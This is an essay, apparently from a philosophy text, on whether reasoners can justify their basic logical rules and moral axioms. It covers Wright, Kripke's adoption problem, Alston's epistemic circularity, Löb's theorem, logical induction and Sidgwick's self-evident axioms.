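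A description of where people stop is not yet a reason to think that they are right to stop there. Wright tries to supply one in a 2004 paper, "Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?". Every inquiry has presuppositions, which one could not doubt without doubting the point of the inquiry or one's fitness to carry it out. Wright holds that an inquirer is *entitled* to trust a presupposition, without any evidence for it, if

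- she has no sufficient reason to think it false, and
- any attempt to justify it would rely on further presuppositions that are no more secure.

Modus ponens seems to qualify, at least for simple conditionals. A detective who works out who was in the house presupposes that such reasoning is reliable. She has no good reason to doubt it, and any argument for it would have to use rules that are no safer. Tonk does not qualify, because its absurd results are enough reason to think it unreliable.

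Wright's view avoids rule-circular arguments and does not require special insight. It also explains why demanding a proof of modus ponens seems unreasonable. But Wright accepts that an entitlement to a presupposition is not evidence that it is true. Critics object that he has given inquirers a practical reason to accept the presupposition but no reason to think it true, just as a climber with only one rope has a reason to use it but no reason to think it will hold. Entitlements may also conflict. An advocate of the Logic of Paradox can say that he knows of no sufficient reason to think his own basic rules unreliable and that any defence of them would presuppose something no more secure. It is hard to see why his opponent would be entitled to trust her rules if he is not entitled to trust his.

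In *Logical Non-cognitivism*, Wright takes up another of Wittgenstein's ideas, that logic is "antecedent to truth". On such a view, accepting modus ponens might not amount to knowing a fact, so there would be no fact to seek evidence for.

### Whether anyone could adopt a basic rule

In 1974 the logician Saul Kripke used Carroll's story against the idea that people can choose their logic. W. V. Quine had argued that logical laws can be revised in light of experience, like any scientific theory, and Hilary Putnam had proposed changing logic to fit quantum mechanics. Kripke asked how accepting a new rule could lead someone to start using it.

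He imagined a man who does not see that a general statement implies its instances. The man believes that all ravens are black. Someone tells him that there is a raven in a closed box, and he has no idea what colour it is. Someone then teaches him the principle that every general statement implies each of its instances. He is reasonable and trusting, so he believes it. But the principle is itself a general statement. To conclude from it that "All ravens are black" implies something about this raven, he would have to infer an instance from a general statement, which he can't do.

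Modus ponens leads to the same difficulty. A statement of the rule is something like "If you have P and 'If P, then Q', you may infer Q". Someone who has those premises and accepts this statement has to use modus ponens to conclude that he may infer Q. Romina Padró, who now publishes as Romina Birman, named this the adoption problem. Birman (2024), in *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, describes adopting a rule as accepting it and, as a result, beginning to infer in accordance with it. The only people who would need to adopt a basic rule are those who do not already infer by it, and they are unable to do so.

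Fairbank and Hlobil restate the problem as four claims that cannot all be true.

1. To adopt a rule rationally, a person who could not infer by it before must become able to do so by accepting it.
2. To become able in this way, she must first reason from a statement of the rule.
3. With some basic rules, reasoning from the statement requires using the rule itself.
4. People can rationally adopt any logical rule.

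Philosophers have denied each of the four. Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, treat inference as a skill. People learn to ride a bicycle, but not by accepting a proposition about bicycles. Similarly, on their view, a coach could train the man with the raven until he made the inference by himself. This explains how he could change, but it gives up the idea that accepting the principle is what changes him.

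Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, deny that following a rule always involves reasoning from a statement of it. The assumption that it does is natural in chess, where a player might check that her position meets the conditions for castling and conclude that she may castle. But they think a different problem remains, because nobody can state certain basic rules without using the words those rules govern. A person who did not already reason with "if" would not understand the statement he was supposed to accept.

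Nava (2025), in *Adopting an Inference Rule*, offers a more optimistic account, on which a statement of the rule guides a person's reasoning while she is learning it, and she becomes able to use the rule only at the end. The process requires her to use six other rules, including modus ponens, although Nava denies that these six are indispensable. This would explain how a student learns an unfamiliar rule from a textbook, but it is less clear that the process would help someone who had none of the six.

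Rubin (2025), in *Indicative Conditionals and the Adoption Problem*, argues that because nobody can adopt modus ponens, the logic of ordinary conditionals has to make it valid. McGee could reply that applying "If you have these premises, you may infer Q" requires modus ponens only for a simple conditional, and he never doubted it there.

Kripke's argument also concerns people who lack a rule and try to adopt it. It does not rule out giving up a rule one already has, as Priest's followers have tried to do. Boghossian and Wright argue separately that experience could never refute some logical principles, because scientists have to reason to find out that experience conflicts with a theory. Even if they are right, it follows only that scientists must keep some principles while they revise others.

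### Watching oneself infer

If Kripke is right, a person's use of modus ponens does not come from accepting a principle, so finding the principle obvious cannot first entitle her to reason by it. She could instead examine the inference itself. When she concludes that the library is closed, she may notice that she believes the two premises, that she has drawn the conclusion, and that it seems to follow.

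Laurence BonJour, a later defender of rational insight, suggested that such an examination can reveal more. On his view, when someone thinks about triangles, the property of being triangular is itself present in the thought, and a kind of introspection can reveal what the property is like. Boghossian replies that the property would be equally present in the belief that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees and in the belief that they add up to 320, so examining the contents of these beliefs would not explain why only one of them is justified.

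She might offer as evidence the introspective report that Z seems to her to follow from A and B. The Tortoise could accept this report, and also accept that if something seems to her to follow, then it does, but still decline to conclude that Z follows. To draw that conclusion from her own report, she has to use modus ponens again.

Introspection is more useful for finding out which inference she made. Suppose she knows that the library is closed if it is Tuesday, finds the doors locked, and concludes that it is Tuesday. If she goes back over her thoughts straight away, she may notice that she started from the locked doors. She can then see what is wrong by remembering a fact about the library, that it also closes on public holidays. McGee found his exceptions to modus ponens in the same way. He noticed that he believed the premises but not the conclusion, and then had to think about elections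 and fish to decide whether he or the rule was wrong.

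## Whether a reasoner can certify its own reliability

McGee questioned one kind of inference by comparing its conclusion with what he already believed about elections. To catch a single mistake this way, a person only needs to trust some of her judgments more than others. Establishing that her judgment as a whole is reliable is harder, because she has to use that same judgment to check it.

Suppose a man wonders whether his moral sense is reliable. He writes down ten of its judgments, such as that it was cruel to leave a lame horse untreated. He considers each one again, finds that all ten were correct, and concludes that his moral sense is reliable. Hardly anyone would accept this as good evidence, although ten correct readings in ten trials would be respectable evidence that a thermometer is reliable.

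### Track records and crystal balls

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, analysed arguments of this kind, using perception as his main example. Someone lists a large and varied sample of perceptual beliefs and notes which were true:

1. On Monday, Ann formed the perceptual belief that there was a goldfinch outside the window, and there was.
2. On Tuesday, Bill formed the perceptual belief that there was a tree in front of him, and there was.
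3. The list goes on, and 97 per cent of the beliefs on it were true.
4. So perception is reliable.

The conclusion is not one of the premises, so the argument is not circular in the way that "p, therefore p" is. But to find out whether there was a goldfinch, somebody has to look. A camera does not help, since somebody has to look at the photograph. Even an ecology so advanced that it could predict the position of every goldfinch would rest on observations. Alston calls the argument *epistemically circular*, because it relies on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. He calls a source *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has this defect, and he finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic. (The rule-circular defence of modus ponens has a similar problem on a smaller scale.)

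Alston thinks the argument can justify its conclusion. Suppose a person is justified in a perceptual belief whenever she bases it on how things look and has no strong reason to doubt it. She can then be justified in believing each premise without first being justified in believing that perception is reliable. She assumes its reliability in practice, but she needs no justification for doing so. The premises can therefore newly justify the conclusion. A person who has only relied on perception in practice can use the argument to form an explicit and justified belief that it is reliable, though the argument cannot persuade someone who really doubts perception, because he will not accept the premises.

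This breaks down if she insists on examining every premise. To show that she is justified in believing that there was a goldfinch, she cites the principle that beliefs based on how things look are justified. On Alston's view, this principle is correct only if perception is reliable. So to show that she is justified in accepting it, she must show that she is justified in thinking perception reliable, which is where she began, and this time the conclusion really is among the premises. Alston infers that no belief can have what he calls full reflective justification, which requires a person to have shown that every premise she uses is justified. He does not find this alarming. He says one can secure any particular belief as firmly as one likes, but cannot also secure what supports it, what supports that, and so on. This does not help the sceptic, though it also does not help a person who hoped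 to show by her own reflection that she had stopped her chain of reasons in a good place.

Suppose a woman asks a crystal ball whether its last ten answers were right, sees ten ticks in the glass, and concludes that it is reliable. Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, uses a crystal ball to illustrate the worry that, without some restriction, people could certify any source of belief this way. Alston can answer that her premises are unjustified because crystal balls are unreliable. That seems right, but she can use this answer to tell a good track record from a bad one only if she already knows which sources are reliable. Alston made the point himself in later work. A track-record argument can show that perception is reliable if it is, and the same is true of crystal balls.

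The worry arises even if nobody has doubts. Stewart Cohen called it the problem of easy knowledge, and Jonathan Vogel illustrated it with a driver who trusts her petrol gauge without evidence that it works. Whenever the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right again. After a month she has a perfect record for the gauge, though she has never checked the tank.

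Her procedure is useless because a broken gauge would have scored just as well. The man with ten moral verdicts could do slightly better by putting the list away for a year and judging the cases again. He could fail this test, because his new verdicts might differ from the old ones. But passing it would show only that his judgment is consistent, and consistent judgments can still be wrong.

Michael Bergmann distinguishes malignant from benign epistemic circularity. It is malignant when a person doubts a source, or ought to, and tries to settle her doubt with an argument that relies on that source. If she suspects that a man is a liar, for example, she cannot settle the matter by asking him. The circularity is benign when she has no doubts about the source and no reason for any. She may then properly come to believe that her memory is reliable because it has served her well, even though she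 has to remember the occasions on which it did.

This explains why some circular reasoning seems innocent, but it is less useful for first principles, because people usually look for a defence of their moral sense after something has made them question it, such as meeting someone sensible who disagrees. At that point the circularity is malignant. A crystal gazer who has never had doubts also avoids malignant circularity, unless she ought to have them. Bergmann would say that her beliefs are still unjustified because they do not come from a properly working faculty, but she cannot discover this by reflecting on them.

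### A shortcut in introspection

The crystal ball problem also arises for introspection. In *Introspection and Inference*, Silins argues that judging that p justifies a person in believing that she believes that p, without the help of any further belief. This justification is fallible. In his example, someone judges that a flight leaves at 1:20, then realises that the judgment was a slip and that she did not believe it. But if a judgment gives her justification so directly, she seems able to reason as follows.

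1. I believe that the flight leaves at 1:20. (*Her judgment that it does justifies this.*)
2. If I believe it, then I did not just judge it without believing it.
3. So I did not just make a slip of that kind.

The steps are valid, but it would be absurd to rule out a slip in this way. Some philosophers conclude that judgments never give immediate justification for beliefs about one's own beliefs. Silins thinks instead that the inference fails for a reason to do with probability. Let E be the hypothesis that she judged that the flight leaves at 1:20 without believing it, and let J be the fact that she judged it. E entails J, so

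P(E given J) = P(E) / P(J),

which is never less than P(E). Learning J cannot make E less likely, and normally makes it more likely.

Suppose, for example, that she initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that she would make the judgment, and that 2 per cent of such judgments are slips. The chance of a slip was then 1 per cent, and it rises to 2 per cent once she has made the judgment. She can now be 98 per cent confident that she believes the flight leaves at 1:20, which may be much more confident than she was before, but her confidence that she has not made a slip has fallen from 99 per cent to 98. Evidence can support a claim without supporting everything that follows from it. In a case that Silins takes from James Pryor, learning that a neighbour's pet is hairless supports the claim that it belongs to a certain hairless breed of cat, but not the claim that it is a cat.

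Silins does not apply his diagnosis to first principles, but it seems to extend to them. Let E be the hypothesis that suffering seems bad to a person but is not bad. E entails that suffering seems bad to her, so finding this out by introspection gives her no evidence against E. The seeming may still be a good reason to believe that suffering is bad, as phenomenal conservatives hold, but she needs some other reason to think that the seeming is not misleading. Silins is inclined to say that people have a default entitlement to dismiss the possibility of such errors until they have a significant reason to suspect one, though he leaves open where this entitlement comes from.

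### Induction on trial before itself

Most people would defend induction, expecting the future to resemble the past, by pointing out that it has worked. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that this defence is circular but argues that some circular arguments are legitimate. He takes the same view of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts.

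He uses an urn to show that observations alone cannot settle the matter. Someone has drawn nine balls, three red and six white. If she assumes that the urn's maker picked a fixed chance of red at random between 0 and 1, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If she assumes that the urn started with ten balls of each colour, the chance is 7/11, because seven of the remaining eleven are red. The rules of probability determine how she should revise her opinions, but not which opinions she should start with.

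Yudkowsky does not exempt any starting point from questioning. He asks how well Occam's razor has worked, whether the universe looks like a place where it would work, and how brains that use it could have evolved. He can only answer these questions with the brain he has. Nelson had argued that nobody can certify a criterion of truth without already relying on it, and Yudkowsky does not claim otherwise, but he thinks people should still put their full effort into examining their starting points.

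Yudkowsky contrasts this with a sheet of paper on which someone has written that the whole sheet is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. The sheet also supports itself, but we find no plausible story about how true information about helium could have got onto it. We do have a plausible story about how natural selection could have produced roughly reliable brains. An honest examination of a method can also count against it. Yudkowsky observes that people who lose their religion usually start doubting while they are still religious, when prayers go unanswered or a doctrine makes no sense by its own standards.

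Yudkowsky also raises the main objection himself. He imagines minds that think an event becomes *less* likely the more often it has happened. Asked why they keep using a method that always fails, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" Their method therefore passes its own test. Yudkowsky answers that natural selection would quickly have eliminated such minds, and that ours were not picked at random. But the evidence for natural selection is itself inductive, and these minds would draw the opposite conclusion from it. He does not expect to persuade them, since no argument can be explained to a rock, and he admits that someone might call a scrap of paper with "Trust me" written on it a reflective loop.

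This is good advice about how to inquire, because examining a method is how we find out whether it fails by its own standards. But a method and its opposite may both pass that test. If they do, then however thoroughly a person has examined her method, the test supports it no more than it supports the opposite one.

### Löb's theorem

Deduction might seem to offer something better than a track record, since a mathematical system could perhaps prove that whatever it proves is true. In the early twentieth century, David Hilbert hoped that mathematicians could at least prove their systems free of contradiction by elementary means.

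Take Peano arithmetic, the standard system of axioms for the whole numbers. The logician Kurt Gödel showed how to code statements and proofs as numbers, so that some statements of arithmetic are in effect about what arithmetic can prove. Write □P for "P is provable in this system". The claim that the system is trustworthy about P is then

□P → P,

or "if P is provable, then P". It sounds harmless, and one might expect the system to prove it for every P. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that this is impossible unless the system is inconsistent. His theorem is that *if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P*. It can establish that its proofs of P are trustworthy only if it can prove P anyway.

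The proof uses three facts about provability.

- (a) If the system proves A, it also proves □A.
- (b) The system proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- (c) The system proves □A → □□A.

It also uses a sentence L that the system proves to be equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Gödel's coding method guarantees that such a sentence exists for any P. If the system proves □P → P, it can then prove every line below.

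1. L ↔ (□L → P). (*This is how we chose L.*)
2. □(L → (□L → P)). (*From 1, by (a).*)
3. □L → □(□L → P). (*From 2, by (b).*)
4. □L → (□□L → □P). (*From 3, by (b).*)
5. □L → □□L. (*By (c).*)
6. □L → □P. (*From 4 and 5.*)
7. □P → P. (*The assumption.*)
8. □L → P. (*From 6 and 7.*)
9. L. (*From 1 and 8, since line 8 is what L is equivalent to.*)
10. □L. (*From 9, by (a).*)
11. P. (*From 8 and 10.*)

The proof works for any sentence P, so if the system proved □P → P for every P, it would prove every P, including "0 = 1".

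Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability. If the system proves that H is equivalent to □H, it also proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem it proves H. Henkin's sentence is therefore true, since it asserts that it is provable.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which he published in 1931, follows from Löb's theorem in a few lines. Let P be a contradiction, ⊥. Then □P → P becomes □⊥ → ⊥. Since ⊥ is false, this means that no contradiction is provable, so the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if the system proves this, it also proves ⊥. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, and the same is true of any stronger system whose axioms a computer could list.

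Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ended the hope that a system like arithmetic could prove its own consistency. But such a proof would have reassured a doubter no more than a suspected liar's assurance that he is honest. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can also prove that it is consistent.

### Smullyan's conceited reasoner

The logician Raymond Smullyan turned these results into puzzles about people. In *Forever Undecided*, he imagines an island where every native is a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A visitor believes this and reasons perfectly in elementary logic. She is also *conceited*, Smullyan's term for someone who believes, of every proposition, that if she ever believes it, it is true. A native tells her, "You will never believe that I am a knight."

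She reasons that if he is a knave, his statement is false, so she will come to believe that he is a knight. But she assumes her beliefs are always true, so he would then *be* a knight. He cannot be both, so she concludes that he is a knight. Now she believes what he said she would never believe, so he is a knave, and she is wrong. If she had been less sure of her own accuracy, her reasoning would not have forced her into the mistake.

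Another puzzle of this kind illustrates Löb's theorem, with a visitor who is also aware of her own reasoning. She knows that she draws the logical consequences of her beliefs. Whenever she believes something, she also believes that she believes it, and she knows that she does this. Smullyan calls a reasoner with these abilities "type 4". The visitor does not know whether today's ferry will sail, but she trusts her judgment about ferries and believes that if she comes to believe it will sail, it will. A native tells her, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, the ferry will sail today."

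1. "Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight," she thinks. "Then I shall believe what he told me. I shall also be aware that I believe he is a knight, so I shall conclude that the ferry will sail."
2. "My judgment about the ferry is sound, so in that case it will sail."
3. "So if I believe that he is a knight, the ferry will sail. But that is just what he said, so he is a knight."
4. "Now I do believe that he is a knight. So the ferry will sail."

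She reaches her belief without learning anything about the weather or the crew. It rests on the native's remark, which plays the role of L, and on her trust in herself. A reasoner of this type can believe "if I believe that p, then p is true" only if she also believes that p. Smullyan concludes, as Gödel did, that no consistent system of the same type can prove its own consistency.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that the most popular formal logics of knowledge and belief have ignored this danger. The usual logics of knowledge include the axiom that whatever a person knows is true, and they allow her to know this axiom. They also imply that if she knows something, she knows that she knows it. If the language also contains sentences like L, Löb's argument implies that she knows everything. Logicians can avoid this by leaving such sentences out of the language.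 Ahrenbach replies that people do reason about self-referential sentences, and proposes weaker axioms instead.

### Ways to recover some self-trust

Löb's theorem concerns a system's trust in itself, so one response is to let a system trust only weaker ones. For example, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, in which mathematicians can do nearly all their work, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Few people are sure of set theory but unsure of arithmetic, so few would find this proof useful. Set theory cannot prove its own consistency, and a stronger system that proved it would itself need to be shown consistent.

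Another response is to add the missing trust as new axioms. Starting from arithmetic, S₀, one forms a new system S₁ by adding, for every statement P, the axiom "if S₀ proves P, then P". Logicians call these axioms *reflection principles*. S₁ proves that S₀ is consistent, and it avoids Löb's theorem because its new axioms are about proofs in S₀, not its own proofs. To trust S₁, one forms S₂ in the same way, and so on. Alan Turing studied such sequences in the 1930s, and Solomon Feferman later developed the theory in detail. One can continue past all the finite stages by combining S₀, S₁, S₂ and the rest into a single system, but that system cannot prove its own consistency either.

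The step from S₀ to S₁ is natural. Anyone who uses arithmetic and believes its theorems seems already committed to the view that what it proves is true. Adding the new axioms makes explicit what she took for granted in practice, which is close to what Alston thought a track-record argument could do for perception. But she has not derived these axioms from the old ones. If S₀ were inconsistent, adding them would not help, and someone with a bad system could just as naturally add matching axioms to it.

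A more recent response replaces proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, while a slow process of deduction supplies proved theorems. Each probability can be thought of as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The algorithm counts as a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that a computer could work out efficiently can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited amount.

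Several kinds of self-knowledge follow from this one requirement. The introspection theorem concerns claims about the inductor's own probabilities, such as "today's probability for this statement is between 60 and 70 per cent". If a computer can efficiently generate a sequence of such claims, the inductor learns to give the true ones probabilities approaching 1 and the false ones probabilities approaching 0. The theorem makes an exception for probabilities very close to either end of the stated range, but this margin also shrinks.

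The exception keeps the liar paradox from causing trouble. Consider the statement "The inductor will give this statement a probability below 80 per cent on day *n*." A high probability would make the statement false, and a low one would make it true. Over a series of such statements, the probabilities approach 80 per cent so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether a given one will fall above or below it.

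Logical inductors also trust their future opinions, in a sense that *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the same work, compares with □P → P. The rough idea is

P_now(A given that P_later(A) > p) ≳ p.

If an inductor learns that it will later be more than 90 per cent confident of A, it should be at least about 90 per cent confident now. The exact form of this principle fails for some self-referential statements. If A is the liar-like statement "P_later(A) is less than p", an inductor that learns that the later probability will be above p should conclude that A is false, even when p is 90 per cent. The theorem that Garrabrant and his co-authors prove therefore gives the present inductor only slightly imprecise information about its future probabilities.

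An inductor working with Peano arithmetic has a similarly qualified trust in arithmetic. If arithmetic is consistent, the inductor becomes nearly certain over time that no proof of a contradiction has *f*(*n*) symbols or fewer, where *n* is the current day and *f* is any computable function, however fast it grows. But the probability it gives to there being no such proof of any length settles strictly between 0 and 1.

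This improves on all-or-nothing self-trust because it shows that a reasoner can have accurate opinions about its own opinions, and some confidence in them, without contradicting itself. But its guarantees concern the long run. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, one could ruin all of an inductor's probabilities on day 23 and it would still be a logical inductor. It cannot use the theorems to determine whether today is such a day. The inductor also learns from a steady supply of proved theorems, which let traders profit from its mistakes, but someone who wonders whether her moral sense is reliable has no comparable supply of settled answers.

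### Proof and human justification

Löb's theorem leaves open whether a person can be justified in trusting her own reasoning. The theorem applies to systems that satisfy (a), (b) and (c), and people do not obviously satisfy any of them. We fail to draw most of the consequences of our beliefs, so (b) is at best an idealisation. The counterpart of (c) for knowledge is that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it. Williamson rejects this for much the same reason he denies that a woman who feels cold can always know that she does.

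A person also usually assumes something weaker than □P → P about herself. She thinks that most of her considered judgments are true, not that all of them are. In Alston's example, 97 per cent of the perceptual beliefs were true, which is enough to call perception reliable. Löb's argument does not apply to this weaker claim, because line 7 requires a guarantee about the particular statement P.

Mathematicians have good reasons to believe many claims without relying on a proof. They are very confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and it would be odd to call them unreasonable because arithmetic does not prove it. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) discusses another example, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number from 1 to N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime. If we treat the primality of x and of x + 2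 as independent, the chance that both are prime is about 1/(ln N)², so there should be roughly N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N. This grows without limit, which is a reason to expect infinitely many pairs.

The reasoning is open to correction. If x is a prime greater than 2, then x + 2 is odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Once mathematicians allow for this and similar connections, the estimate rises by about 30 per cent. Without such corrections, the same reasoning wrongly predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

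A person's trust in her own judgment could be justified in the same provisional way, as a reasonable estimate that she would give up if she noticed something she had overlooked. But anyone who lists a few consecutive numbers can see the mistake about x and x + 1. The man with ten moral verdicts would need a check that could expose his mistakes as plainly, and consulting his moral sense again would not provide it.

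## Sidgwick's self-evident moral axioms

Henry Sidgwick thought that people could check their moral judgments better by testing a few very general principles in several ways than by relying on their moral sense alone. In *The Methods of Ethics*, which he published in 1874 and revised for the rest of his life, he called a moral judgment an *intuition* if a person seems to know its truth immediately, without reasoning. An intuition in this sense can be false. Sidgwick treated whether someone has an intuition, whether it is correct and where it came from as separate questions. A person can answer only the first by introspection, and she may get even that wrong, because people often mistake a blind impulse, a vague preference or a familiar opinion for an intuition.

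### Three axioms

Sidgwick examined the rules of ordinary morality and concluded that none of them is self-evident. For example, nearly everyone agrees that people should keep their promises, but it is less clear whether a promise still binds someone when the person who received it has died and can no longer release them from it. Once the rule is precise enough to settle such cases, people no longer agree on it, and it no longer seems obvious.

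Sidgwick thought that more abstract principles survive this treatment. He found three.

- *Justice*: it cannot be right for A to treat B in a way in which it would be wrong for B to treat A, merely because they are two different people. Something in their natures or circumstances must give a reason for the difference.
- *Prudence*: the mere fact that one moment of a person's life comes before another is no reason for her to care more about it. She may prefer a pleasure today because it is more certain than one next year, but not just because it is sooner.
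- *Benevolence*: each person must regard anyone else's good as much as her own, unless it is smaller when she views it impartially, or she is less able to know about it or bring it about.

The axiom of justice is meant to improve on the Golden Rule, which a thief who would welcome an accomplice could cite as a reason to help other thieves. But the axiom gives little guidance by itself. A landlord who evicts any tenant whose rent is a day late can comply with it, as long as he accepts that his own landlord may do the same to him.

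Sidgwick derived benevolence from two other intuitions. One is that nobody's good matters more than anyone else's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". The other is that a rational being must aim at good in general, not only at part of it.

He thought utilitarians, who hold that people should produce as much happiness as possible, needed this axiom. John Stuart Mill had argued that because each person desires her own happiness, the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. Sidgwick replied that this argument has a gap. If Ann wants Ann to be happy and Ben wants Ben to be happy, it does not follow that either wants both to be happy, or ought to.

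### Four conditions

Sidgwick knew that a proposition can seem self-evident but be false. He had judged Spencer's test of inconceivability useful but fallible, and he did not rely on any single test of his own. He held that an apparently self-evident proposition has the highest certainty available to us if it fully meets four conditions.

1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. Careful reflection confirms that it is self-evident.
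3. It is consistent with everything else that one accepts as self-evident.
4. Nobody denies it whose judgment one has no more reason to distrust than one's own.

Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, notices that if careful reflection can establish that a proposition is self-evident, the other conditions on this list seem unnecessary. He suggests that reflection is meant to establish only that the proposition really does *appear* self-evident, so that the person has a genuine intuition and not something that resembles one. Etiquette shows why this check is needed. A well-brought-up person can see what is polite as immediately as she sees what is right, and she may have to think before she realises that its only authority is custom.

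Someone who applies the conditions to the axiom of benevolence may at first think its terms are clear, but the axiom is ambiguous between total and average happiness. If ten people have 8 units of happiness each, adding five people with 4 units each raises the total from 80 to 100 and lowers the average from 8 to about 6.7. The axiom does not settle whether this is more good or less. Sidgwick could say that it concerns only how to weigh one person's good against another's, and that he deals with totals and averages elsewhere. Still, a person might never notice the ambiguity by introspection without being shown an example.

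She then reflects on whether the axiom strikes her as self-evident. Sidgwick reports that "I ought to keep my promises" seemed to him to need a reason, while benevolence seemed as plain as the axiom that equals added to equals give equals. The woman can find out by introspection whether the axiom of benevolence seems self-evident to her, but it is harder to tell whether it seems so because she understands it or because she has heard since childhood that she should love her neighbour. The experiments of Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people often answer such questions about causes badly. Sidgwick allowed that studying the history of an intuition may alert someone to a source of error.

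To check consistency, she needs introspection to find out what her other intuitions are, and logic to work out whether they conflict. To check agreement, she has to ask other people, because introspection can't tell her whether any of them deny the axiom. Sidgwick holds that if someone does deny it, and she has no more reason to suspect that person's judgment than her own, comparing the two judgments must reduce her, at least for a time, to "a state of neutrality".

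Sidgwick did little to check whether others found his axioms self-evident, and nobody had surveyed ordinary people about them. Hurka complains that Sidgwick cited only two philosophers, Samuel Clarke and Immanuel Kant, and an imaginary "plain man" who would admit without hesitation that he must not seek his own happiness if that meant sacrificing someone else's greater happiness.

Kant is an awkward ally, because he thought some acts, such as lying, are wrong even when they do more good than harm. Hurka argues that Sidgwick shifted between two versions of the axiom. In the strong version, a person must always do whatever produces the most good for everyone, which Kant and many others deny. In the weak version, she must do so only *other things being equal*, so a duty not to lie or kill may outweigh the duty to produce good. Many people would accept the weak version, but utilitarianism does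 not follow from it. Hurka adds that Sidgwick faulted the rules of ordinary morality for this same kind of shift.

A defender of Sidgwick can read the axiom more narrowly, as requiring a person to give everyone's good equal weight whenever she is promoting good, but leaving open whether there are also rules against lying and killing. Kant could perhaps agree to that, and the utilitarian would have to argue separately that there are no such rules. But even the narrow version implies that a father has no basic reason to favour his own child. Sidgwick answered that people usually do the most good by looking after those close to them. Many fathers would reply that their reason to favour their children does not depend on whether doing so produces the most good.

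### Egoism against benevolence

Ruth and Simon examined their moral judgments and each reported a single principle, different from the other's. Sidgwick found two conflicting principles in his own mind. If a woman can spare a stranger ten years of pain by enduring five years of similar pain herself, benevolence requires her to do it. But Sidgwick also held that it is irrational for a person to sacrifice her own happiness to any other end. This is close to egoism, the view that each person's ultimate aim should be her own greatest happiness.

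The axiom of prudence, as Sidgwick usually stated it, does not lead to egoism, because a utilitarian can also refuse to favour the present over the future. Egoism requires the further claim that a person should put her own life, taken as a whole, ahead of other people's. Hurka thinks Sidgwick must have understood prudence in this stronger sense, since otherwise it would not conflict with benevolence.

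In *The establishment of ethical first principles* (1879), Sidgwick explained how someone might defend a principle that needs no proof. If a person doesn't see that the principle is self-evident, one can try to connect it with something she already accepts. With an egoist, one might start from her claim that her happiness is good. If she means that it is good from the point of view of the universe, she must explain why her happiness matters more from that point of view than anyone else's.

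But the egoist can decline to say anything about the universe and say only that her happiness is the ultimate end *for her*. Sidgwick had no answer to this. He agreed with common sense that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and he did not see how anyone could prove that this distinction makes no difference to what a person should ultimately aim at.

By Sidgwick's third condition, at least one of the two conflicting intuitions must be mistaken. The conflict does not show which one, and he could not find out by introspecting again, because both still seemed true. He saw that the two principles would never recommend different acts if a just God rewarded unselfish people after death, but he had no intuition that there is such a God. G. E. Moore and C. D. Broad doubted that even such a God would resolve the conflict, since the principles would still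 give competing explanations of *why* those acts are right. *Sidgwick's Ethics* (Skelton 2025) critically examines Sidgwick's arguments for utilitarianism, for egoism and for the conflict between them.

### Understanding and seeming

Later philosophers have tried to explain more exactly how a self-evident proposition could justify belief in it. Robert Audi gives the most widely used definition. As Dabbagh (2018) sets it out in *The Seeming Account of Self-Evidence*, a self-evident proposition is a truth such that

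- (a) anyone who adequately understands it is justified, in virtue of that understanding, in believing it, and
- (b) anyone who believes it on the basis of that understanding knows it.

To understand a proposition adequately, a person must be able to apply it to a range of cases and see some of what follows from it. A self-evident proposition need not be obvious. Most people have to think about one of Audi's examples, "If there have never been any siblings, there have never been any first cousins". People can also understand a self-evident proposition without believing it, so Audi can accept that Williamson's characters Peter and Stephen understand "Every vixen is a vixen" although they reject it.

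Since only truths count as self-evident, a person cannot establish by introspection alone that a proposition is self-evident. Another example that Dabbagh takes from Audi unintentionally illustrates this: "The mother-in-law of my father's son-in-law is my mother." This seems right to many people once they have worked through it. But the speaker's father may have a married daughter by his first wife. That daughter's husband is the father's son-in-law, and his mother-in-law is the first wife, not the speaker's mother. The proposition is false for such a speaker.

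Audi distinguishes knowing a self-evident proposition from knowing *that* it is self-evident. A child may know some simple arithmetic without having the concept of self-evidence. In the same way, if "Suffering is bad" is self-evident, a person who understands it may be justified in ending a chain of reasons there without being able to show that it is a good place to end.

Dabbagh objects that understanding a proposition is not evidence for it, because evidence raises the probability that a proposition is true and merely understanding it does not. The objection has some force, because people have to understand falsehoods to reject them, and Sidgwick understood both egoism and benevolence. Dabbagh proposes that adequate understanding makes a self-evident proposition *seem* true, and that this seeming is what justifies belief.

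One could reply on Audi's behalf that a person who understands "All vixens are female" needs no further evidence for it. Dabbagh's proposal also faces a difficulty, because a moral principle's seeming true raises its probability only if principles that seem true are more likely to be true than principles that do not. A moral sceptic will deny that they are, and Dabbagh cannot assume it in an argument against the sceptic.

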